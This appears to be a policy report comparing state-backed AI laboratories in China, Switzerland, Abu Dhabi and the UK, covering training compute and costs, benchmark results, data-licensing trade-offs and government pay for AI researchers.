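Some of the people who worked on Wu Dao now run leading private laboratories. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the project and is chief scientist of Zhipu. Yang Zhilin contributed to it and founded Moonshot in 2023. Both also helped develop GLM, a language-model design published in 2021 by researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing academy and elsewhere. Zhipu still uses the GLM name for its models, one of which later became the starting point for Atria Dawn, returning some of this work to a public institution.

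The academy did not create these companies, however. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019, two years before Wu Dao 2.0, so its founders were already in business when they worked on the model. Yang had studied at Tsinghua and at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The academy gave researchers like these a large project and computing power when few Chinese investors cared about language models. That support may have mattered a lot, but no one can know what they would have done without it.

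Companies also train researchers who later work elsewhere. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) examined a list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, more than at any other employer, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing. The 16 include the founder of the private laboratory StepFun and Wang Zhongyuan, who now heads the Beijing academy. People can also work for a company and a state-backed laboratory at the same time. Lin Dahua, a co-founder of SenseTime, is a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory and a co-author of Bai and colleagues' paper.

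### Did the state laboratories fall behind?

In 2021 a state-backed institute had the world's largest model, Wu Dao 2.0. By 2026, the best model from any of the three laboratories was built on a private company's work, and PanGu belonged to Huawei. On this record, the public laboratories lost the lead as soon as companies took language models seriously. The decline was probably smaller than it looks, because Wu Dao 2.0 was not clearly the best model in 2021.

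The laboratories' defenders can reply that the laboratories were never meant to compete with companies. Documents from the time support this for Peng Cheng. Gao Wen, who directs the laboratory, wrote in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (2020), before the current boom, that its purpose was to supply computing power, data and open models to other AI researchers. Peng Cheng therefore deserves credit for helping Huawei and Baidu even if nobody uses a Peng Cheng chatbot.

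The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a more mixed case. A recruiting notice it placed at Tsinghua lists training talented people among the academy's purposes. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, said in 2025 that it does "what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025). But Huang called the companies that came out of it a by-product, and the academy tried to build the most powerful model in the world. It can fairly claim credit for training people, though describing Wu Dao as mainly a training exercise would reinterpret the project after the fact.

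Shanghai AI Laboratory competes with private laboratories but also shares its work. Its *Intern Large Models* lists 130 models and free software for training, running and testing models. Its published methods, such as the draft model that speeds up reinforcement learning, could also save companies money. Fewer people seem to want its largest models. On Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview had about 7,000 downloads in a month and the finished 397-billion-parameter model had 410, although many Chinese users download models elsewhere.

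The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is devoted solely to general intelligence and has room for 1,000 staff, according to CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. Its director has compared its importance to that of China's nuclear weapons and satellite programs. Neither of the Shanghai papers lists any of the institute's models among the leading competitors, which is weak evidence that ambition and public money were not enough to produce a leading model.

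Overall, China's public laboratories seem to have done useful early work before companies overtook them. That might satisfy a government that wants a strong national industry, but one that wants its own capability, for example for classified work, would find that its best people and ideas had left.

### Public money on both sides

The comparison between state-backed and private laboratories is imperfect because the private ones also receive state support. WireScreen traced 18.1% of the ownership of Moonshot's Chinese company to 18 government bodies, none of which appears on its shareholder register. The largest holding, 7.4%, belongs to the national pension fund. Government bodies own 4.9% of Zhipu, and Tsinghua owns another 3.5%. But WireScreen also found that none of the five leading start-ups began as a state-owned company. State investors generally arrived later, so their money cannot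 explain the founders' early success.

Subsidies affect the cost of computing more directly. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) of support for AI (Jin, 2025, *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation*). According to City News Service, 6 billion yuan is for computing, including rebates of up to 30% on rented capacity. Another 3 billion helps firms pay for other companies' models, which gives private laboratories more customers, and the last billion goes toward training data. A company that received the full rebate would pay 70 yuan for every 100 yuan of computing, so the true cost would be 43% higher than its accounts showed. That difference could reverse the ranking of two laboratories with similar costs, but it is much smaller than the differences between developers' methods, which Mertens and colleagues put at up to 61-fold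 among smaller models.

Chip restrictions also affect some laboratories more than others. The US government has put the Beijing academy and Peng Cheng on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. This makes their work harder than DeepSeek's was when it trained V3 on Nvidia chips. But being on the list evidently does not prevent a laboratory from doing well, since Zhipu had been on it for at least a year when it released GLM-5, then the best open-weight model in the world.

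Shanghai AI Laboratory had already trained a trillion-parameter model and knew better than any outsider what pretraining would cost, yet it started at least part of its next generation from Alibaba's weights. This is perhaps the most telling evidence, but because the weights were free, it shows only that Alibaba had made a good model, not how much Alibaba had spent to make it.

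## Switzerland's Apertus and Abu Dhabi's Falcon: public money, similar computation, different results

Shanghai AI Laboratory built on Alibaba's weights and so skipped most of the cost of pretraining. Switzerland and Abu Dhabi have used public money to pretrain large models from scratch. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, released Apertus in September 2025 after training it on Alps, a public supercomputer. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released Falcon-180B in September 2023 after training it on chips in Amazon's cloud. The newspaper Al Bayan (2026) describes TII as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council.

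Both runs used more computation than DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3, but V3 was a much better model than either run produced. A shortage of computation therefore can't explain the difference.

### Two ways to organize a run

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17, three leaders and about 70 other contributors to the Swiss project, most of them from the two universities and the national supercomputing center. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs.

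Alps has Nvidia chips, and the team built on Nvidia's training software, so they avoided much of the work that Argonne had to do for Intel's chips. Apertus-70B took about 75 times as much computation as AuroraGPT-7B. So a public supercomputer that many scientists share can handle a big training run, at least if most AI software supports its chips.

The smaller model's speed gives an estimate of the run's length. In a later stage of training, on texts of 8,000 tokens, that model processed about 6,150 tokens a second per GPU. That is 295 trillion FLOP a second, or roughly 30% of the chip's peak. If the 70-billion-parameter model ran as efficiently, it needed about 5.9 million GPU-hours. The team doubled the number of servers after 4.4 trillion tokens, so the run would have taken about 11 weeks without interruptions.

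Training went very smoothly. The 70-billion-parameter model produced an invalid error value once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team returned to an earlier saved state. The only real failure was a switch to 8-bit arithmetic late in the run. It made training about 26% faster, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply and the team went back to 16-bit arithmetic. The experiment covered only 2% of the run's tokens, so it wasted little computation. DeepSeek had published its own 8-bit method months earlier, which suggests that such methods are hard to adopt even after they are published.

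*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) credits a single "Falcon LLM Team" at TII. The team used up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older generation than the ones in Alps. The links between Amazon's servers were slow for training, so TII wrote its own software to split the model across the servers. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35–50% utilization, the run would have taken 6.7 to 9.6 million GPU-hours, or 10 to 14 weeks on all 4,096 chips.

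### What the runs would cost today

The table prices both runs as if they had used the same chip, with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 40% utilization and renting for $2 an hour. Computation is 6 × active parameters × tokens. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3 and K2-Horizon, a 2026 model from another Abu Dhabi institution.

| Model | Released | Design | Active parameters | Tokens | Computation | Cost |
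| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | dense | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.3m |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | mixture of experts | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.6m |
| Apertus-70B | September 2025 | dense | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $8.8m |
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.3m |

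Apertus was the most expensive run on this basis. At $2 for every hour on the chips each team used, however, Apertus costs about $12 million and Falcon $13 million to $19 million. Falcon costs more because its A100 chips do less than a third as much work in an hour as the chips Apertus used. Neither calculation includes salaries, experiments or data preparation.

### How good were the models?

Falcon-180B was close to the frontier when it came out. Its developer, TII, judged it one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large, though the abstract of TII's report claims only that Falcon "nears" the performance of PaLM-2-Large.

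The developers of Falcon, V3 and Apertus did not test their models under the same conditions, so their scores can't be compared directly. TII used HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and MMLU, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), and the Swiss team also used all four. But details such as how many worked examples the prompt includes can change a score by many points. Apertus-70B scored 64.0% on HellaSwag before post-training and 78.1% afterwards, when the team also used a different scoring method.

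The gap between Apertus and V3 is too large for such details to explain. After post-training, Apertus-70B scored 69.6% on MMLU, while DeepSeek reported 88.5% for V3.

A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. It has the same number of parameters and the same dense design, and it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took almost exactly as much computation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested both models themselves, along with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B. The table gives their scores, in percent, before post-training. TII also used the first four tests.

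| Test | Apertus-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | OLMo 2 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.2 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 71.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 70.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 64.0 | 56.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 73.3 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect, many languages) | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 60.1 |
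| SwitzerlandQA (Swiss knowledge) | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 62.4 |

Apertus matched Llama on simple language tasks and did better on some multilingual ones, but it scored much lower on tests of knowledge. On the Swiss team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, it trailed even OLMo 2, which has less than half as many parameters.

### Why the Swiss run fell short

Falcon's early release date explains much of its weakness. If training methods become four to five times as efficient each year, a developer in December 2024 would have needed only about a sixth or a seventh of Falcon's computation for the same result. Apertus's release date makes its result look worse. Nine months after V3, when Apertus came out, an average developer could have matched V3 with about a third of its computation, but Apertus used nearly twice as much as V3 and was weaker.

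Model design also affects how much computation training takes. The best measurement of this comes from the K2 project at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi's government founded. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which under 5 billion are active. The team trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh as much computation as the dense one and scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four standard tests. It also used a new kind of attention, so the saving doesn't come entirely from the mixture-of-experts design.

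The Swiss team considered a mixture of experts but chose a dense model because they had not tested the sparse design enough to risk using it in the main run. This was reasonable for a group training its first model of this size, although a sparse model might have given them similar results with a small fraction of the computation. But the dense design can't explain why Apertus did worse than Llama or Qwen2.5, which are also dense.

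Apertus improved much less with size than Llama did. On seven tests of factual knowledge, Apertus-8B averaged 56.9% and Apertus-70B averaged 58.9%, a gain of two points with almost nine times as much computation. Llama's average rose by 13.5 points between the same two sizes.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate too low. The learning rate controls how much the model's parameters change at each training step. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly and may not get the full benefit of its data. The maximum rate was 0.00011 for the small model and 0.00001 for the large one. The K2 Team later found that the best rate falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Applied to the small model's rate, this gives

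0.00011 × √(8 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.000037,

nearly four times the rate the Swiss team used. The K2 rule comes from a different training algorithm, so this is only a rough check, but it points the same way as the team's own suspicion. A low learning rate may also be why training went so smoothly.

The team says a tight schedule kept it from working out how the rate should change with model size. In small tests, its methods let a model with 7 billion parameters match OLMo 2's error using 30% fewer tokens. But most design tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the final run's computation. More trials at intermediate sizes would have added little computation by comparison. OpenAI spends heavily on experiments, which can prevent such problems in large runs.

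Apertus's training data probably contributed to the difference as well. Code and mathematics made up only about 3% of the material available for the first stage of training and about 11% for the last, compared with over a third, by file size, of the pretraining data that the K2 Team released. After post-training, Apertus-70B scored 30.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 60.3% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 67.8%.

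Part of that gap comes from post-training. The Swiss team trained Apertus on about four million example conversations and then on judgments of which answers were better. It did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, although most of the competing models had been trained with something similar. An earlier K2 model used less than a tenth of Apertus-70B's pretraining computation. According to LLM360's *K2*, it had 65 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. In the Swiss evaluation, its chat version still averaged 59.5% on six coding and mathematics tests, compared with 54.4% for Apertus-70B. Apertus was ahead on knowledge, culture and following instructions, but slightly behind on reasoning.

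### The price of lawful data

The Swiss team set out to use only data that owners had not withheld, publish everything needed to reproduce the model, and serve people who speak less common languages. It can fairly reply that it was not trying to build the best possible chatbot. The team deserves credit for these aims because they were central from the start, and it also measured some of the trade-offs they involved.

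Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to crawl them. Most developers who respect such requests check for them only when they collect a page. The Swiss team checked the files of the largest websites in January 2025 and removed the pages of any site that had opted out by then, including pages that others had collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Enough text remained to train on 15 trillion tokens, so the effect on the model depends on how good the removed pages were. Publishers with valuable archives have the most reason to opt out, so the filter may have lowered the quality of the data more than removing the same share of text at random would have.

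The team used a method called Goldfish loss to stop the model from reciting its training data. The model processes every token, but the calculation that adjusts its parameters leaves out about 2% of them, so the model is never trained to reproduce a complete passage. The team planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and the finished models reproduced them no better than books that were not in the data. At the prices in the cost table, 2% of the run is worth about $175,000, which is a small price for removing one of the main legal risks of publishing a model.

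Licence restrictions on post-training data seemed to reduce performance more. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model once on a popular set of examples and once on the same set without those whose licences did not allow commercial use and redistribution. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the average loss at 5.8%, but the figures they give for that average match just one of the 13 scores they list. The mean of all 13 fell from 46.6% to 43.5%, a relative loss of nearly 7%.

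Nearly all of that loss came from two versions of MMLU, and the mean of the other 11 scores did not change. The score fell by half on the stricter version of MMLU, which accepts answers only in a particular form, and by about a quarter on the more lenient one. The removed examples may therefore have taught the model how to present its answers as well as what to answer. The finished Apertus-8B, trained on a different and larger set of permitted examples, scored 60.9% on MMLU. The loss from using only lawful data thus seems mostly avoidable for a team with time to find substitutes.

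### Languages and openness

About 40% of Apertus's pretraining data was in languages other than English, and the data covered 1,811 languages. The team did not train an English-only version for comparison, so nobody knows how much this reduced the model's performance in English. Apertus-70B scored highest on XCOPA among the models compared, and it translated better than Llama 3.3 70B between German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. Few companies would find Romansh profitable, which makes it a good use of public money. But Qwen2.5-72B did better than Apertus on knowledge tests covering dozens of languages, so a government that only wants a capable multilingual model could adapt an existing one.

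Openness seems to require few extra resources. Publishing a model's data, code and intermediate versions takes staff time and storage, but hardly any computation compared with a training run. Openness mainly limits which data a team can use. OLMo 2 is as open as Apertus and scored higher on most English tests, and K2-Horizon is further evidence that open models can be good.

### Abu Dhabi's K2 models

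MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2-Horizon, a set of six models, on September 3, 2026. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, and MBZUAI (2026) calls them the largest fully open AI models in history. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release should show policymakers that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive", according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

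The institute developed K2-Horizon after several earlier generations of models. The first K2 was followed by *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), which the team reported was better than Qwen2.5-72B. The institute then worked with the Emirati company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras to develop K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, according to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*. For K2-Horizon, the team reused its method for choosing learning rates, its system for detecting faults and much of its software.

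The largest model's training was much less stable than Apertus's. The K2 Team had to return to an older saved state 40 times. Near step 199,555, the model's error jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and restarting from the latest saved state usually led to another jump at almost the same step. Engineers got past that point by going back about 3,500 steps, but more jumps followed a little later. The team believes the jumps may have continued so late because it held the learning rate at its maximum throughout pretraining. The model still turned out much better than Apertus, which suggests that stable training is a poor indicator of a model's quality.

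Post-training was also more ambitious. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions for work such as searching the web, doing office tasks and using software tools. It merged their parameters into one model, which took minutes, and then trained that model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. The four million Swiss examples would total 4 billion tokens, about an eightieth as many, if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.

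The $3.3 million in the cost table excludes the cost of using AI models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of the institute's pretraining data. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 30 billion active parameters would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate that text, a quarter of the computation used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. The institute could spread this cost over several models by reusing the text. If other developers trained the models that generated it, K2-Horizon also benefits from computation that Abu Dhabi did not pay for.

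### Do high pay and rented chips remove the handicaps?

The Emirates can offer their laboratories several advantages that public laboratories elsewhere lack: money, few of the purchasing rules that slow the US Department of Energy, and no personal income tax. An employer in a country that taxes a researcher's pay at 40% would have to offer about $167,000 to match every $100,000 in Abu Dhabi. How much TII or MBZUAI pays is unclear, so the effect of salaries on their results is hard to separate from other factors.

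Renting clearly helped TII move faster. It finished Falcon-180B more than a year before Argonne opened Aurora to researchers, because it did not need to build a machine or wait for a new chip. It also was not left owning 4,096 A100s when better chips arrived. But TII had to accept Amazon's slow connections and write software to cope with them, whereas a laboratory that buys its own machine can choose its network.

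Good pay and quick access to chips seem to have helped TII, but they did not keep it at the frontier. One successful training run made it a serious competitor in 2023, but competitors then improved their methods several times over, and keeping up would have required a new model every year or so. MBZUAI, which works for the same government in the same city, has come closer to the leading models in 2026 with less computation than TII used for Falcon-180B. Its advantage seems to come from training successive generations of models and carrying its methods and software from each to the next. A government that funds a single impressive model and then stops would get little of that benefit.

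### Where the three programs stand in late 2026

K2-Horizon is the closest to the frontier. The K2 Team compared its largest model with four recent open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and it ranked first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with software. It scored 65.3% on Toolathlon-Verified, which tests the use of many software tools, beating all four and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It was weakest in expert scientific reasoning. IFM ran many of the tests itself, but its *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* states that the competitors' scores come from Artificial Analysis where available. GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best model when the K2 report appeared in November, so K2-Horizon belongs near the front of the open models but behind the best private ones.

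TII now seems to have a much narrower aim than claiming one of the three best models in the world. In October 2026 it launched three Arabic models, and *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents one of them as a model that learns the Emirati dialect and culture. This is a sensible niche for a public institute because large companies have little reason to fill it.

The Swiss AI Initiative released 16 small Apertus models in June 2026, according to its site *APERTVS.ai*, and Apertus 1.5 followed in July. The improvements in version 1.5 include image and other non-text input, reasoning, longer texts and better instruction following, according to the initiative's *Apertus*. These address several of the first version's weaknesses. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and real uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks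 that limit the model's competitiveness.

The project is also trying to get more user feedback, which private laboratories have in abundance. Under an agreement from September 2026, users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, can choose to share feedback with the Apertus researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). People who volunteer feedback may not be typical users, but they could reveal faults that the team's own tests miss.

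## Hiring AI researchers into government

Abu Dhabi can pay its researchers more or less what it likes, but most governments use civil service-wide pay scales that stop far below what frontier laboratories pay. The best test of whether these governments can still hire frontier researchers is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 to employ researchers who could otherwise work at those laboratories. AISI looks for dangers in other developers' models and does not train frontier models, so it is better evidence about recruitment than about the efficiency of a state laboratory.

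### Pay and recruitment at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that had 14 AI researchers in 2023, according to a ministerial answer to the British Parliament republished on the website Parallel Parliament. AISI says that by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million ($89 million) a year in funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. These sums are large for a body of this kind, but £66 million would pay for less than a day of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

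AISI also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The machines, which it shares with other researchers, together cost about an eighteenth as much as Colossus 2.

An advertisement that closed in September 2026 offered between £65,000 and £145,000 for a job on the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team. The job sits outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital work because it requires expertise in frontier AI. The top figure combines an ordinary salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the salary, so it adds about £21,600.

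AISI's maximum pay has not risen since 2025, when an advertisement in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* also offered £145,000. AISI has since raised the salary by £5,835 and cut the allowance by the same amount, so staff in the top band gained only a slightly bigger pension.

AISI could afford to pay more. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, they would cost £16.7 million a year including pensions, about a quarter of the budget. The pay ceiling therefore seems to reflect civil service rules more than a lack of money.

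Applicants for technical jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. Everyone needs a basic background check, and some jobs require a higher clearance. The two middle clearance levels usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from San Francisco can start on much of the work but may have to wait years to join the most secret projects.

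How long AISI takes to fill a job is unclear, but another British unit had serious trouble with hiring delays. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds software for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the government blamed the underspend on slow recruitment. The incubator had 43 of its planned 70 staff in September 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and only 46 the following June.

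### Research on other people's models

According to DSIT, the government's science and technology department, AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, and its free evaluation software, Inspect, has become widely known. The government moved AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in 2026, according to the *machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

AISI does some of its work quickly. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

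In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A company has little commercial reason to run such a study, but governments need to know how persuasive AI is. The research is good, and AISI's pay ceiling evidently did not prevent it.

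Training a frontier model requires different experience. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, although AISI claims privileged access to the companies' development approaches. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, writes that some research is easiest to do inside an AI company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or work that needs complete access to a frontier model's internals. Irving used to think that this covered most of the important safety research, but now thinks independent groups can do far more. But a state program to build frontier models would need to do the kind of work that Irving considers easiest inside a company.

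### A tour of duty

AISI has attracted people that frontier labs wanted. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, one of the red team's leaders, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some call a "tour of duty" in government.

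Researchers may join government for only a limited time. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped found AISI, left after two years in government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* covers an earlier change of leadership, in which Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott.

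In June 2026 Beaumont was still interim director, Leung was chief technology officer and Irving was chief scientist, but by the end of November none of them held those jobs. Irving left after about two years to move back to California for family reasons and start a nonprofit. Leung stepped back because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's new directors.

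Neither Irving nor Leung gave pay as a reason for leaving, and both still advise the AI Security Institute. But a laboratory in the middle of a long training run would find it hard to replace its three most senior people in six months. In October the institute was inviting potential research directors to get in touch.

### American pay and citizenship rules

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Most federal employees on the general pay scale could earn at most about $197,000 in 2026, almost the same as AISI's £145,000. Agencies can ask for permission to pay more for a few critical posts, but normally only up to about $250,000.

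CAISI has a pay ceiling similar to AISI's but far less money. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. Spent entirely on staff, that would pay for only about 40 people at the federal ceiling, assuming benefits add 30%. CAISI has done useful work, including a 2025 evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. But it has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months and left no permanent successor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A researcher considering a job there might worry about that at least as much as about pay.

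Citizenship rules also limit which researchers the government can hire. American agencies generally hire only citizens into the civil service, and a security clearance normally requires citizenship too. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, but a program open only to citizens would still have to turn away many of the people who build frontier models.

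Contractor-run national laboratories have more freedom in hiring and can pay more. They can hire foreigners for unclassified work, although some of them need extra government approval. In 2025 the government would reimburse up to about $670,000 of a contractor employee's annual pay, more than three times the federal pay ceiling, and the law allows exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. Laboratories rarely pay researchers close to that, however. A state program could also have uncleared staff pretrain a model on public text and cleared staff adapt it for secret work, if the government let the uncleared staff handle the model's parameters.

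### What private laboratories offer

The largest offers came in 2025, when Meta tried to recruit a new AI team from its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years, or about $62 million a year, which is about 320 times AISI's pay ceiling. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, as much as $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta disputed that description.

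These offers went to a handful of people. Across all employees, OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per person in 2025, the *Journal* reported. Anthropic's stock pay in the third quarter of 2026 was about $800,000 per employee, annualized. Both averages include staff who do no research, so researchers probably receive more. The value of the stock also depends on how the company does.

### The cost of 300 researchers

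The table shows what a core research team of 300 would cost a government at several pay rates and compares each cost with a $20 billion annual budget. That budget is somewhat less than the $25 billion OpenAI would spend on research computing in 2026 if research took half of its $50 billion computing commitment.

| Pay | Cost per person | Cost of 300 people | Share of $20bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
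| AISI's top band, with pension | $224,000 | $67m | 0.3% |
| National laboratory (assumed) | $350,000 | $105m | 0.5% |
| US reimbursement limit for contractors | $670,000 | $201m | 1.0% |
| Private laboratory (assumed) | $2m | $600m | 3.0% |
| Private laboratory, highly sought-after staff (assumed) | $10m | $3bn | 15.0% |

Paying researchers the private rate of $2 million each would cost $533 million a year more than government pay, or 2.7% of the budget. It would still cost $495 million more than national-laboratory pay. If better-paid researchers made the rest of the program 3% more productive, the extra money would pay for itself. That gain is small compared with the effect of research methods, which can change the computation a model needs several times over.

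Pay rules are the main barrier for a program of this size. A legislature willing to spend $20 billion could find another $500 million for salaries, but it would have to accept that a public employee could earn ten times as much as the minister in charge.

The conclusion depends on the program's budget and team size. The same pay difference would take up more than half of a $1 billion budget. AISI's 100 technical staff would cost $200 million at private rates, over twice its whole budget. With 1,500 researchers, the difference would be $2.7 billion, or 13% of the $20 billion budget. In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs, which makes pay look far more important. But Anthropic's spending on computing has since grown about fourfold a year.

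Matching private pay might not be enough to recruit researchers, since companies can raise their offers too. But a government might need far fewer star researchers than Meta tried to hire. DeepSeek seems to have got more from its mostly young staff than many better-funded labs get from famous researchers.

### Does mission make up for pay?

AISI is the best evidence that governments can attract AI researchers. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he took his first government job after ten years in AI because coordination between developers and governments was important and too few people worked on it. AISI grew from 14 researchers to more than 100 in about three years.

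But nobody outside AISI knows how many candidates turned it down because of the money, and AISI does not seem to publish how many of its staff leave each year. The institute's growth is evidence that mission helps with recruitment, but it is much less certain that it helps with retention.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic presents itself as a company devoted to safety, and Meta can pay as much as anyone, so the ranking is consistent with the idea that mission helps retain staff. But Anthropic's employees also had stock that was rising quickly, and leaving early could mean giving up part of it, so the figures don't show how much of the retention was due to mission rather than money.

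AISI's mission may also be unusually attractive to AI researchers, because many of them worry about the dangers of AI and AISI pays them to study those dangers. A program to build a more powerful model for the military would appeal to different, and perhaps fewer, people. The CAISI director's quick exit also suggests that a public mission doesn't keep people at an unstable institution.

*Reflections on AISI* gives some reason for optimism. Irving found that bureaucratic obstacles shrank over time, because each success persuaded officials to give AISI more freedom. A new state laboratory would not have that record of success in its first years.

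### Planning for people to leave

Lockwood proposes that American laboratories plan for constant turnover of AI researchers instead of expecting to keep them. The model is the postdoctoral programs that accompany the Department of Energy's large computer purchases, in which young scientists adapt software to a new machine and then often move to industry. Lockwood also suggests sabbaticals, joint appointments and other ways to improve what a laboratory can offer. Lockwood considers work-life balance a poor substitute because many technology companies also offer it and highly motivated people overwork wherever they are.

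Planning for turnover is realistic, but slow hiring leaves many posts empty. Suppose researchers stay for two years and each job takes six months to fill. Each job is empty for six months out of every 30, so a team with 300 posts has 240 people on average. If researchers stayed for four years, the average would be 267. New arrivals also need time to learn the software. MBZUAI improved its K2 models by carrying methods from one generation to the next, which would be harder if most of the team had left in between. A laboratory that expected turnover would need a permanent core, probably of engineers, and very good records of failed experiments.

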